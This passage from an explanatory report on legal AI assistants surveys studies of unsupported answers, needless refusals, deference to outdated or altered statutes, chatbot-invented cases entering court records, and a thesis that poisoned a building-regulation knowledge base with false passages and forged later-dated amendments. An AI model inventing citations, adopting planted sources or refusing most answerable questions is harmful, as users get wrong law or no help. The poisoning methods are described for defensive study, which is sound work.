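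Exceptions are also easy to miss, even when the search finds the article that contains them. Li and colleagues give an example that they present as a success. In a conversation about a killing, the system said that a thirteen-year-old was not criminally responsible because Article 17 of China's Criminal Law exempts children under fourteen. Since 2021, however, the same article has allowed the prosecution of children from the age of twelve for certain killings, with the approval of the Supreme People's Procuratorate. The answer omits this exception, which might apply.

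Standard wording can also lead a search to the wrong document. This happened when Reuter and colleagues searched non-disclosure agreements. One question named the company Evelozcity and asked whether the agreement let the other party independently develop similar information. The retriever returned the heading of a different company's agreement. Such contracts are almost identical apart from names, dates and a few terms, and a passage cut from the middle may not name the parties.

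The researchers had a language model summarise each document in about 150 characters and added the summary to every passage from it. Across four collections of contracts and privacy policies, this roughly halved the share of retrieved passages that came from the wrong document. Summaries designed with legal experts to highlight what made each document distinctive were no better overall. In the Evelozcity example, the search found the right agreement with these summaries but returned its opening boilerplate, while with the simpler summary it returned the relevant clause. The study did not cover statutes or court decisions, and it measured only the search, so it does not show how many wrong answers the summaries would prevent.

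### Can a model tell that the law is incomplete?

If the search fails, the model is the last component that could detect that text is missing. Chae and colleagues tested this with 3,395 multiple-choice questions, each requiring two linked provisions. They gave five models both provisions or only the first. One option was that the question could not be answered, and they instructed the models to choose it if the text did not contain the answer.

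With only the first provision, GPT-4o chose that option 72% of the time. The other four models, all with downloadable weights, did so between 43% and 54% of the time. Otherwise, the models gave answers that the text did not support. Some of those answers may still have been true, since GPT-4o got 67% of the questions right from memory when it had no provisions. The test therefore measures whether a model's answers are supported by its sources, and it overstates how often a user would get incorrect legal information.

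Further training on legal texts made this problem worse for two of the models. They answered more questions correctly but became less likely to abstain when the second provision was missing. A developer who tested only with complete sources would see the improvement but not the drop in abstention.

Models can be misled more by having some of the relevant law than by having none of it. *CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) gave models questions from Korean legal aid records with all, some or none of the provisions needed to answer them. The models had to pick the missing statute from a list or say that they needed nothing more. When they had none of the needed provisions, they received related ones that did not answer the question. GPT-5, at a low reasoning setting, was right 97% of the time with all the needed provisions, 76% with none and 65% with some. Jung and colleagues suggest that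 a partly relevant text prompts the model to fill in the rest from memory. The 279 questions came from only 22 consultations, so the exact figures could easily change with a wider sample.

More reasoning did not help GPT-5 when it had only part of the law. It scored 72% at its minimal reasoning setting, seven points higher than at the low setting. But when it had the complete law, it was less accurate at the minimal setting, scoring 89%. The extra reasoning may have made it more willing to treat the text it had as sufficient. Similarly, *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that training models to reason reduced abstention by an average of 24% in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a general test that includes many unanswerable questions.

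These legal tests gave the models the texts directly. In practice, an assistant has to infer from its search results that a text is missing, and a single search gives it little evidence for that. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK* that a system that searches repeatedly can reword its query based on what it has found.

Repeated failed searches can also suggest that the text isn't in the database. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a test that deleted the supporting passages from three general, non-legal collections. A system that combined keyword and similarity search declined to answer 77% of the affected questions and gave false answers to 13%. A system that searched for required combinations of words declined 83% and gave false answers to 8%. This is probably because a strict word search can return nothing, while a similarity search always returns something. The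 advantage may be smaller for law, because an empty keyword search may only mean that the statute uses a different word.

### Wrong answers and needless refusals

Making assistants more cautious can keep them from answering when the governing text is missing, but it also leads them to reject questions they could have answered. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, measured both effects with 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to choose which of five holdings the court was citing it for, or answer that none of them fits. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

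Six language models wrongly chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 passages. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option and write no text. Jev, the most cautious of the four, wrongly chose a holding in 30% of the passages. But when the correct holding was among the options, Jev rejected all five 26% of the time, compared with less than 8% for every language model.

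The table compares these results with those of Chae and colleagues.

| Test and model | Gave an answer when the needed text was missing | Abstained when it was there |
|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues: GPT-4o | 28% | 13% |
| Chae and colleagues: Qwen3-32B | 46% | 4% |
| Chae and colleagues: HyperClovaX-14B | 57% | 5% |
| Demir: Jev | 30% | 26% |
| Demir: Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% |
| Demir: Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% |

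In both tests, the model that gave the fewest unsupported answers also abstained needlessly most often. GPT-4o was cautious, but when both provisions were available it was wrong only 1.3% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Qwen3-32B. The choice of model can also matter more than its level of caution. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a wrong holding less than half as often as Claude Haiku 5.5, while abstaining needlessly only slightly more often. The language models in Demir's test were mostly small, cheap ones at low reasoning settings, so the strongest current models may do better.

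A second model can catch some errors. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model from Perplexity gave the same one, and otherwise sent the question to a person. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, while needless reviews, in which the correct holding was present, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is about one extra needless review for each wrong citation avoided. Most lawyers would probably accept this, since a review takes a little time and a wrong citation can lead to court sanctions.

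Demir also looked for the best policy if one wrong citation is as bad as ten needless reviews. For most pairs of models, this more cautious policy sent more than half of all questions to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. A tool that sends so many questions to a person saves much less work. Demir knows of no study that measures how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review, and argues that the lawyer or firm, not the vendor, should choose the balance between the two.

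The same trade-off appears when the law is complete but the user has left out a fact. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* points out that people without a lawyer often don't know which facts matter. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado and withheld at least one decisive fact from 56% of them. They gave four AI products the relevant statutes and the state's guidance for its staff. On average, the products identified only 15% of the incomplete cases as undecidable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The prompt asked for a "clear determination", which probably discouraged the models from withholding a decision.

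With a stricter prompt to withhold a decision if critical facts were missing, GPT-5.2 handled 90% of the incomplete cases correctly, up from 30%. But its accuracy fell from 85% to 68% on cases where the claimant had supplied all the critical facts.

The researchers largely avoided this trade-off by splitting the work into steps. One call to the model lists every requirement in the law, a second compares the list with the facts, and a third reviews the result before the system decides. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this method was right in 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. When the researchers merged the review into the second step, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%. The test covers one area of law in one state, and real files contain conflicting accounts as well as missing facts. If the search misses a provision, the list will also lack its requirements, and the system may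 decide the case without them.

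## Does the model correct a false source or repeat it?

A wrong text in the database does harm only if the model bases its answer on it. Models learn a good deal of law in training, so a model given a repealed article may still have the current rule in its memory. When the text supplied with a question (the "context") contradicts what the model learned in training, researchers call this a context-memory conflict. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reviews this research and notes that models can rely on retrieved text too little or too much.

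### Why no fixed rule is safe

A developer could instruct the model always to follow the retrieved text. This helps when the law has changed since training, as in the German test by Prior and colleagues. A model's memory can also be out of date when the amendment is old. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 correctly answered all 20 questions on two settled areas of Indian contract law, but only 7 of 10 on an area that the legislature had amended in 2018, years before the model's training ended. The study suggests that decades of older case law outweigh the amendment in what the model has learned. Ten questions are too few to measure the effect, but a model with outdated memory would do better to follow an up-to-date statute.

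Telling the model to prefer the retrieved text over its memory does harm when the text is wrong and the memory is right, but the opposite instruction would defeat the purpose of the database. Sometimes both are wrong. For example, when a question is about the French corporate tax rate in 2023, the model might remember the 2018 rate and receive a text with the 2020 rate.

The right choice also depends on the kind of source. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* points out that a blog post, a dissenting opinion and a controlling statute can't support the same claims.

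In experiments on general knowledge, models did not consistently favor either a false source or what they had learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several of these experiments. When researchers only swapped a name in a passage, models kept to what they had learned 47% of the time. When the false passage was fluent and coherent, they followed it 96% of the time. When given 50 to 100 passages, they relied on their training in less than 3.6% of cases. These results date from 2021 to 2024, but *Task Matters* (2025) also found that models follow a text more readily when it is plausible. A repealed statute is a highly plausible false source because it was once the law.

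Models may also fail to use a correct source on the questions where lawyers need one. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a conference keynote, reports that a supplied text was least likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time or are in dispute. An assistant could therefore still state an old rule after the retriever has found the new one.

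### What one outdated document does

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measures how often an outdated source makes a model abandon a correct answer. The outdated documents report advice or rules that were once correct and, despite the paper's title, were not planted to deceive. The test has 317 questions whose correct answers have changed, including 100 on law. One legal example is the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which overruled *Chevron* and ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies' readings of the law.

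The researchers asked each question without any document and kept only those the model answered correctly. They then added one outdated document and asked again. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers and agreed with human graders on 92.5% of a sample of 200. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong.

| Model | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 of 60 (20%) | 37 of 56 (66%) |
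| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 of 75 (35%) | 58 of 64 (91%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34 of 55 (62%) | 39 of 51 (76%) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 33 of 54 (61%) | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 12 of 46 (26%) | 74 of 83 (89%) |

Knowing the law well only partly protects a model from a false source. Without a document, GPT-5.5 correctly answered at least 92% of the questions in every field, but one outdated text led it to abandon about a quarter of its correct legal answers. The test had only 46 legal questions, so the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

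The figures for the Llama and Qwen models come from tests in which the prompt told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, and a heading falsely presented the document as the most current one available. Some legal assistants, including the Indian one described earlier, have a similar instruction. With a neutral heading and no such instruction, the document still overturned 44% of Qwen2.5 7B's correct legal answers and 17% of Llama 3.1 8B's.

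Current documents had the opposite effect, leading models to the right answer on 97% to 100% of the medical questions they had got wrong from memory. The models could therefore use a source, but they were much worse at telling whether it still applied.

Detecting a problem with a document did not reliably stop a model from following it. When asked directly, Llama 3.1 8B labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded. But when it had to answer questions using those documents, it got 35 of the 53 questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. Its labels were also unreliable, since it marked 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded too.

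### Dates and expiry dates

Another experiment by Ahmed and colleagues suggests a remedy. For each of 50 rules or recommendations with a known end date, they showed a model the same old document twice, asking once about a day when the document was still valid and once about a day after it had lapsed. The right answer therefore depended on the date in the question.

When the prompt gave only the dates of the document and the question, the larger models Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B made the required switch in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases, respectively. When the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 cases. Llama switched in 47, and in all 50 when the end date appeared in a small table. The two small models improved much less.

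A developer whose database holds each provision's end date should therefore pass that date to the model with the text. A publication date alone isn't enough, because a statute from 1985 may still be in force while one from 2023 has lapsed.

Ranking documents partly by how recent they are helps only if the recorded dates are right. The researchers also tested this method with one current and two outdated documents for each question. With correct dates, it reduced the share of legal questions that GPT-4o first answered correctly and then got wrong from 70% to 61%. With incorrect dates, the ranking never put the current document first, which was worse than ignoring dates.

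### Altered European laws

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the legal text is false rather than outdated. They built 1,127 multiple-choice questions from pairs of European Union acts dating from 1953 to 2025. Each pair is linked by one of seven relations, such as one act repealing the other, correcting it, or extending how long it is valid. Every question has four options and asks about the legal effect of the relation.

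Seven models answered from memory, then with the genuine texts of both acts, and then with altered texts. Gemini 3 Flash, which was not among the seven, wrote the alterations. It received the question and the correct answer, and its instructions were to mislead the reader without ever stating the wrong answer outright. It could do so in four ways:

- change the dates on which an act takes effect or expires;
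- change its scope, such as the territory it covers or its exceptions;
- change which act takes precedence or depends on the other;
- add distracting material that suggests a wrong reading.

One question asks which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983, after a new fisheries regulation had entered into force. The new regulation replaced the rules for saithe, but an earlier one still applied to herring. The altered version adds the word "uniform" to the new regulation's title, along with clauses that extend it to all fishing voyages and replace "all temporary arrangements". The provisions on herring are no longer in their usual place. A reader would reasonably conclude that the new regulation covers both fish, which is one of the wrong answer options.

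The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The medical questions come from a set of exam questions, and another system generated their background passages.

| Model | Law, memory | Law, genuine text | Law, altered text | Medicine, memory | Medicine, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7 | 79.8 | 17.7 | 64.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 18.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 11.9 |
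| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4 | 87.3 | 19.5 | 67.6 | 13.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 18.8 |

Random guessing would score about 25%. Six of the seven models scored below that on altered law, so the false texts must have led them to particular wrong answers. The prompt had warned them to watch for details that might be incomplete or misleading.

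Many of these errors replaced a correct answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 70.5% of the legal questions right from memory and 14.0% with altered texts. The altered texts therefore overturned at least 80% of its correct answers, and more if the 14.0% included questions it had got wrong from memory. The same calculation gives a minimum of 32% for Llama 3.1 8B and minimums between 59% and 79% for the other models. Some of the correct answers from memory were probably lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn.

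GPT-OSS 20B scored 88.4% on the genuine texts, but only 35.7% when the researchers falsified a fifth of the passages and about 15% when they falsified all of them.

Some legal relations were especially easy to falsify. When a later act replaces an earlier one without expressly repealing it, the reader has to infer the replacement from the content of both acts. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 98.8% of questions about such replacements correctly with genuine texts and 4.7% with altered ones. On questions about whether one act extends the application of another, it still answered 44.2% correctly with altered texts.

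### How far the test can be trusted

Molfetta and colleagues interpret the results as deference to authority, but for many questions the models had little information besides the altered text. The system that generated the questions was supposed to write ones that a reader could not answer without the documents. Few lawyers could say from memory which regulation governed herring on a given day in 1983, and a lawyer who had only the altered text would probably choose the same wrong option. The test shows that models rarely detect a carefully falsified text, but it is less clear how often they ignored something they knew.

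The falsifications are also more misleading than most accidental errors would be. A scanning error is not designed to produce a particular wrong answer, and it may leave the text obviously garbled. A forged document or a deliberate attack could resemble the falsifications much more closely.

The questions were also machine-generated. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them using instructions chosen with the help of GPT-5 mini's ratings, and three other models audited a sample of 100. The multiple-choice format also prevents models from giving the best answer a careful assistant could give, that the texts look inconsistent and someone should check the original. The reasoning models ran at low reasoning settings, and none of the seven models tested is among the strongest of late 2026. A current model that reasons for longer might detect more of the alterations.

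### Law compared with medicine

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models are more easily misled in law than in medicine, where facts are more stable. The two GPT-OSS models fit this conclusion because, when given altered passages, they still answered more than half of the medical questions correctly but only about 13% of the legal ones. The other models don't fit it. With altered passages, four of the seven models scored lower in medicine than in law, and five of the seven lost more in medicine compared with their scores from memory. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, outdated documents also overturned a larger share of medical answers than legal ones in every model listed above.

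The comparison is also slightly uneven because the prompts differed. The medical prompt included a more explicit warning that the passages could be partly incorrect, while the legal prompt included an instruction to work out how one act affected the other.

Law and medicine differ more clearly in how much sources helped the models. Genuine texts raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 27 points in law but by less than 3 in medicine. A medical assistant that ignored its documents would lose little on these exam questions, while a legal assistant would get far more answers wrong. Ignoring sources in general is therefore not a workable defence against false ones in law.

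### Do larger models resist better?

The paper also concludes that larger models resist false texts less well, but this effect nearly disappears within a model family. The larger Qwen model did slightly better than the smaller one, and the two GPT-OSS models scored almost the same. Across families, GPT-OSS 120B scored 13.4% on altered law while the much smaller Qwen3 8B scored 20.3%, but these models come from different companies and differ in much more than size.

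Llama 3.1 8B resisted the altered texts best, but it also made the least use of the genuine ones. A model that makes little use of its sources will look robust in a test with false texts, so developers should look at both scores together.

Ahmed and colleagues found no consistent effect of size either. The larger Llama model abandoned more correct legal answers than the smaller one, while the two Qwen models were nearly identical. A more capable model likely has more correct knowledge to lose. Neither study provides evidence that a larger model solves the problem.

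### An early attempt to train for it

Cui, Li and colleagues at Peking University recognised the problem of false sources early. Their 2023 paper, *ChatLaw*, presented a Chinese legal assistant that combined a 13-billion-parameter language model with a searchable collection of laws. The abstract describes a method to help models "overcome errors present in reference data". The method is based on self-attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the different parts of its input.

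The rest of the paper neither describes nor tests this method. It explains how the team trained the model on legal questions and answers, and how a separate model extracted keywords from users' questions to improve the search. One search result in the paper shows why a working method would have been useful. For a user whose photograph someone had misused online, the system retrieved an article of the Civil Code along with one from the 2009 Tort Liability Law, which the Civil Code had replaced in 2021.

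Cui and colleagues tested ChatLaw and other models on 2,000 questions from a decade of China's national judicial examinations. Because all the models had low accuracy, the team ranked them with Elo scores, which are based on head-to-head results. ChatLaw ranked above GPT-4, which the team attributes to the large number of multiple-choice questions in ChatLaw's training data. The result therefore shows that training on exam-style questions helped with exam questions. To show that ChatLaw could overcome errors in its references, the team would have had to give it false or outdated articles and compare its answers with those it gave from correct ones.

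A later version of the paper adds a "legal researcher", a component that searches the internet for the latest provisions and cases to correct mistakes. This second source can help if the database is out of date, but the model still has to choose between the two when they disagree.

### How source errors add up

A simple calculation shows how much a defective database can add to an assistant's error rate. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that 5% of questions draw a defective source and that the model adopts the error in 80% of those cases. When the source is sound, 8% of answers are wrong for other reasons. When the model rejects a defective source, it has to answer with less help, and 30% of its answers are wrong. The overall error rate is then

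0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.119, or 11.9%.

The table divides 10,000 answers in the same way. It also shows what would happen if someone perfectly checked each answer against its source.

| Source and answer | Answers | Check against the source |
|---|---|---|
| Sound source, correct answer | 8,740 | Passes |
| Sound source, wrong answer | 760 | Fails |
| Defective source, error adopted | 400 | Passes, although wrong |
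| Defective source rejected, wrong answer | 30 | Fails |
| Defective source rejected, correct answer | 70 | Fails, although correct |

Of the 1,190 wrong answers, 400 (34%) repeat a false source, and the check passes all of them. It also rejects the 70 answers in which the model correctly overrode a false text. If the assistant withheld every answer that failed the check, 9,140 answers would remain, and 4.4% of them would still be wrong. Measuring only whether answers are faithful to their sources would therefore reward a model for repeating database errors.

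In this example, cleaning up the database reduces errors more than making the model less likely to repeat a defective source. Halving the share of questions that draw a defective source lowers the error rate from 11.9% to about 10.0%. Halving how often the model repeats such a source lowers it only to 10.5%, because a model that doesn't repeat the source often gives a wrong answer anyway. The database matters more when the model is better. If only 4% of answers from sound sources were wrong, the overall error rate would fall to 8.1%, but about half of the remaining errors would come from repeating a defective source.

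The assumed 80% adoption rate is at the high end of the evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted deliberately misleading texts at least 80% of the time, but the outdated legal documents overturned only 26% of GPT-5.5's correct answers. At a 26% adoption rate, 10.0% of all answers would be wrong, and about one in eight of those errors would be repeated from the source. The calculation also assumes that adopting a defective source always produces a wrong answer, but in the Thai court cases discussed earlier, using the amended text often made no difference to the verdict.

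Checking with a second model does not necessarily help. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues described earlier, the faulty record that misled GPT-5.5 also affected other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from catching 23 of the 24 outdated citations to 1, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 17 to 9. Even with a truthful entry that no replacement was on record, Gemini caught only 6.

A warning that the record might be incomplete brought Gemini back to 22. It also increased false alarms on still-valid documents from none to 6 out of 48, the same number as without any record. The warning seems to have made the model disregard the record instead of weighing it against the other evidence.

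### One bad record, many wrong answers

An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A model that misreads accurate texts makes different mistakes on different questions, and a user who asks again may get a better answer. But a faulty record causes the same mistake each time the retriever selects it.

Since January 2025, German tenants have been able to object by email to a notice. If 1,000 tenants asked whether their emails were valid, an assistant that still held the 2024 text and followed the old rule 80% of the time would give 800 of them the same wrong answer. These errors would all favour landlords. Across a million questions on all subjects, they would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the error rate, so a vendor that tracked only the average would hardly notice them.

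Rephrasing the question usually retrieves the same faulty record. A colleague who checks the answer with the same assistant will probably get the same result and may take it as confirmation. A rival product can also repeat the error if both companies license their texts from the same supplier. Comparing several models offers little protection when they are all given the same text.

The damage depends on how often people need the defective records, not on how many there are. One outdated article on dismissal could mislead more people than a thousand errors in obscure fisheries regulations. Correcting a record fixes every future answer that relies on it, but it doesn't help people who have already acted on the old answer unless the company has kept a log of which records each answer used.

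## Can false law enter the database by accident or attack?

A database can take in law that never existed, as well as real law that is out of date, mislabelled or incomplete. Courts have issued opinions that cite cases a chatbot invented, and research services copy those opinions. Someone who can add documents to a knowledge base could also plant false law.

### A fake case in Westlaw and Lexis

In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel of the federal court in Manhattan sanctioned the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. He attached one of the made-up cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his opinion, watermarked with a warning not to cite it.

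According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text of the fake case and added links to the citations in it. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers. Readers can still examine the image, but a text search should no longer match the case's wording.

*Varghese* does not seem to have spread. By June 2026, only one other court had cited it, and that court did so while disciplining a lawyer and describing the danger of invented cases.

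### Invented cases in Georgia court orders

Castel recognised the fake cases before ruling. In two Georgia disputes, trial courts relied on them.

In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a woman asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before the court granted it. His response cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The order rejecting her request, which the husband's lawyer appears to have written, included two of them. The Georgia Court of Appeals set the order aside, required a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500 (Watkins, 2025). It made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases in the order.

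The appeal opinion itself contains invented law that a search could retrieve. Its appendix lists twelve cases that appear not to exist, with realistic citations. It also reproduces the lawyer's summary of one of them, *Johnson v. Johnson*, as a decision awarding fees to the winner of a divorce appeal. In the next paragraph, the judges say they could not find the case and that the statute does not allow such an award. An assistant that splits opinions into passages could retrieve the false rule without this correction, although this is a risk rather than a reported incident.

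The Watkins opinion remains available. An early copy on Lexis has a notice that Lexis editors have not yet reviewed the text, but no warning about invented cases. Counsel Stack, a research company, also carries the opinion.

In the second dispute, a murder case, an assistant district attorney used AI to draft briefs and a proposed order denying a new trial, and did not check the citations. The trial court's order contained at least nine citations that were invented or did not support the point. In *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026), the Supreme Court of Georgia set the order aside and barred lawyers for either side from drafting the replacement. It also suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months and urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully.

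### Two federal rulings withdrawn in 2025

In the federal cases, the errors came from the judges' own offices. On 30 June 2025 a court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Defence lawyers pointed out in a letter, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), that the opinion misstated the outcomes of three cases and attributed numerous quotations to decisions that did not contain them. The judge, Neals (2025), later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission and that the court had released an unreviewed draft by mistake.

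The draft stayed on the public docket for 23 days, long enough for investors suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, to cite it in support of their case. According to Today's General Counsel's *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed*, the investors withdrew the citation after the defence pointed out the inaccuracies. The false law therefore reached a second lawsuit without any legal assistant retrieving it.

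The other ruling, dated 20 July 2025, temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. The ruling misquoted the law and named people who had nothing to do with the case, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The court replaced it three days later. The judge, Wingate (2025), explained that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the ruling.

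Both judges removed the faulty texts from public view so that nobody would cite them, and left notes on the dockets recording the removal. In the new CorMedix opinion, *Levon v. CorMedix Inc*, Neals (2025) acknowledged the withdrawn draft in a one-sentence footnote but did not describe its errors. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the committee, incorrectly complained that the new opinion did not mention the old one.

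Both withdrawn rulings still exist in copies kept by the clerks and in exhibits that parties attached to later filings. The judges' letters do not address copies that research services may have made before the withdrawal. A service that missed the docket note could still store the text as an ordinary ruling. None of these accounts reports that an assistant later repeated the false material.

### Warnings on published opinions

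Westlaw and Lexis now put a warning at the top of opinions that discuss invented authorities. They also try not to link the fake citations, but both have sometimes linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation. UNC Law Library counted 889 opinions with the warning on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw on 5 June 2026. A list by the researcher Damien Charlotin had 1,058 US cases at the start of that month. The lists may use different criteria, but the differences in the counts suggest that some of these opinions are missing from the databases or have no warning.

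In its warning, Westlaw attributes the citations to "a party or counsel" and says they "are not attributable to the Court". This is accurate for *Mata*, but it would be wrong for an order in which a judge had adopted the fake cases.

A warning at the top of an opinion may also fail to reach a language model. If a system retrieves only a passage from the middle, the model receives the warning only if the developer has attached it to every passage. No warning appears until someone notices the problem. The CorMedix draft looked like any other federal opinion until the defence lawyers checked its quotations.

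### What a deliberate attack needs

Poisoning works only if the retriever selects the false text for the question and the model bases its answer on it. The chance of success is therefore the chance of retrieval multiplied by the chance that the model uses the text once it is retrieved. If a system always retrieves a false passage but bases its answer on it one time in five, the attack succeeds 20% of the time. Defences can target either step or keep the false text out of the database.

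A master's thesis by Yingyan He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, measured both steps. The test system used the Approved Documents, the UK government's guidance on meeting building regulations, to answer questions. It ran on a language model from DeepSeek and LightRAG, an open-source program that searches passages of text along with an automatically built graph of the things the documents mention and how they are related.

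Most of the 150 questions were about figures, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The simulated attacker could add documents but could not change existing ones, the model or the settings. For each question, the attacker added one, three or five passages giving a false value. The system answered every question three times. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the false value and left out the correct one.

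| False passages per question | Correct value missing | False value given instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% of answers | 13% of answers |
| 3 | 48% | 16% |
| 5 | 61% | 24% |

These figures average the two halves of the question set. Without an attack, about 90% of answers were correct.

The system found and cited a single false passage every time, but it adopted the passage's claim less often, probably because the genuine text was still there to contradict it. Adding more false passages raised their share of the cited sources from about 22% to 42%, and the model adopted their claims more often. In Molfetta and colleagues' test of altered European laws, the false texts had replaced the genuine ones, and most models did worse than guessing.

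The stated success rate understates the harm because it includes only answers that gave the attacker's value. With five false passages, more than a third of all answers lost the correct value without giving the attacker's, and these are also useless to a builder.

### A forged amendment

The most worrying result came from a much smaller test, in a thesis by He, that used three forged notices, each presented as a 2026 amendment that changed one value. The system retrieved the forged notice for all 18 answers, and every answer stated that the new value had replaced the old one.

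For example, the genuine minimum width for certain escape stairs is 800 mm. The answers typically gave this figure as the rule in the 2019 edition, then said the amendment had raised it to 900 mm. Another forgery lowered the height of guarding at roof edges from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm, which would make a building less safe. The automatic scoring marked 10 of the 18 answers fully correct because they still mentioned the genuine value.

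Three forgeries are too few to give a general success rate, but they suggest why legal databases may be unusually easy to poison. A good legal assistant is supposed to follow later law, so a forger can give a fake amendment a later date without having to discredit the genuine text. A date filter could increase the risk by removing the genuine provision as superseded.

When a larger collection included genuine amendments that had not yet taken effect, the same system presented one as current law in answer to one of five questions.

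### What the defences cost

The thesis tested three defences, alone and together. The first compares every document with a list of approved files and their digital fingerprints, and ranks passages from unlisted files so low that they never reach the model. The second removes graph links that contradict a table of official values. In the third, another model checks each sentence of the answer against its cited source. If this model cannot confirm a sentence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to consult the original.

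These tests used a different attack, aimed at the graph. It had been less successful than the first attack, meeting the thesis's main criterion on 22 of the 150 questions, compared with 33 when the first used the same number of passages. The table covers 72 questions that the attacker had targeted and 78 that the attacker had not.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Targeted questions refused | Targeted questions answered correctly | Other questions answered correctly |
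|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Approved list | 2% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Graph check | 17% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Answer check | 5% | 72% | 5% | 15% |

The approved list was clearly the best defence. The answer check reduced successful attacks mainly by making the system refuse to answer, which left it nearly useless for honest questions. With all three defences on, no attack succeeded, but the system refused about 80% of the targeted questions and answered only 17% correctly. A product advertised as having a zero attack success rate could therefore be one that rarely answers questions.

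Without the approved list, the answer check's confidence scores tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones, because the false passages supported the wrong answers.

The approved list cannot distinguish a forged amendment from a genuine one that nobody has registered. The thesis tested how this affects genuine law, using a real 2026 amendment and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 questions correctly without the amendment, 16 with it in the collection and on the list, and 17 with it in the collection but off the list.

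Leaving the amendment off the list did no harm, but only because LightRAG had already copied its content into the graph's descriptions, which the filter did not inspect. False text could get through the same way. A filter that also checked the descriptions would presumably have blocked the genuine amendment, leaving the assistant with the old rule. He therefore recommends checking documents before the system indexes them, and registering official amendments through an authenticated process. Registration would need to be fast, since any delay leaves a gap in coverage.

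One version of the filter had no measurable effect on accuracy for ordinary questions, while another, with different settings, lowered it by 32 percentage points. The thesis did not test any of the defences against the forged amendment notices.

### Which databases are most exposed?

A closed editorial database such as Westlaw is the hardest to poison from outside, because only the company can add documents. An attacker would have to break into its systems or get false law into a text that the company collects. The Georgia cases show that the second method is possible, since courts signed orders containing invented cases. But it is slow and public, and the opposing party has a strong reason to check the citations.

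False law can enter a law firm's own document store in more ways than it can enter a commercial database such as Westlaw. The store may hold old memos, drafts and opponents' briefs, and many employees may be able to add files. If an opponent's brief cites invented cases, the firm may store it without a warning. The building-regulation test resembles this setting more than it resembles Westlaw, because the collection was small and the attacker needed only permission to add documents. The researcher who ran it advises organisations to restrict that permission and log additions.

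The risk in a public upload system depends on who can search the files. A false document mainly harms the person who uploaded it if each user's files stay separate, but it can mislead every user if they all search the same collection. Archives of court filings carry a milder version of this risk. Outsiders can't upload whatever they like, but any litigant can file a brief. The nonprofit behind CourtListener runs such an archive alongside its collection of opinions, and Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that users can connect several popular AI assistants to CourtListener. An assistant that searches filings as well as opinions needs to treat a brief as one side's argument.

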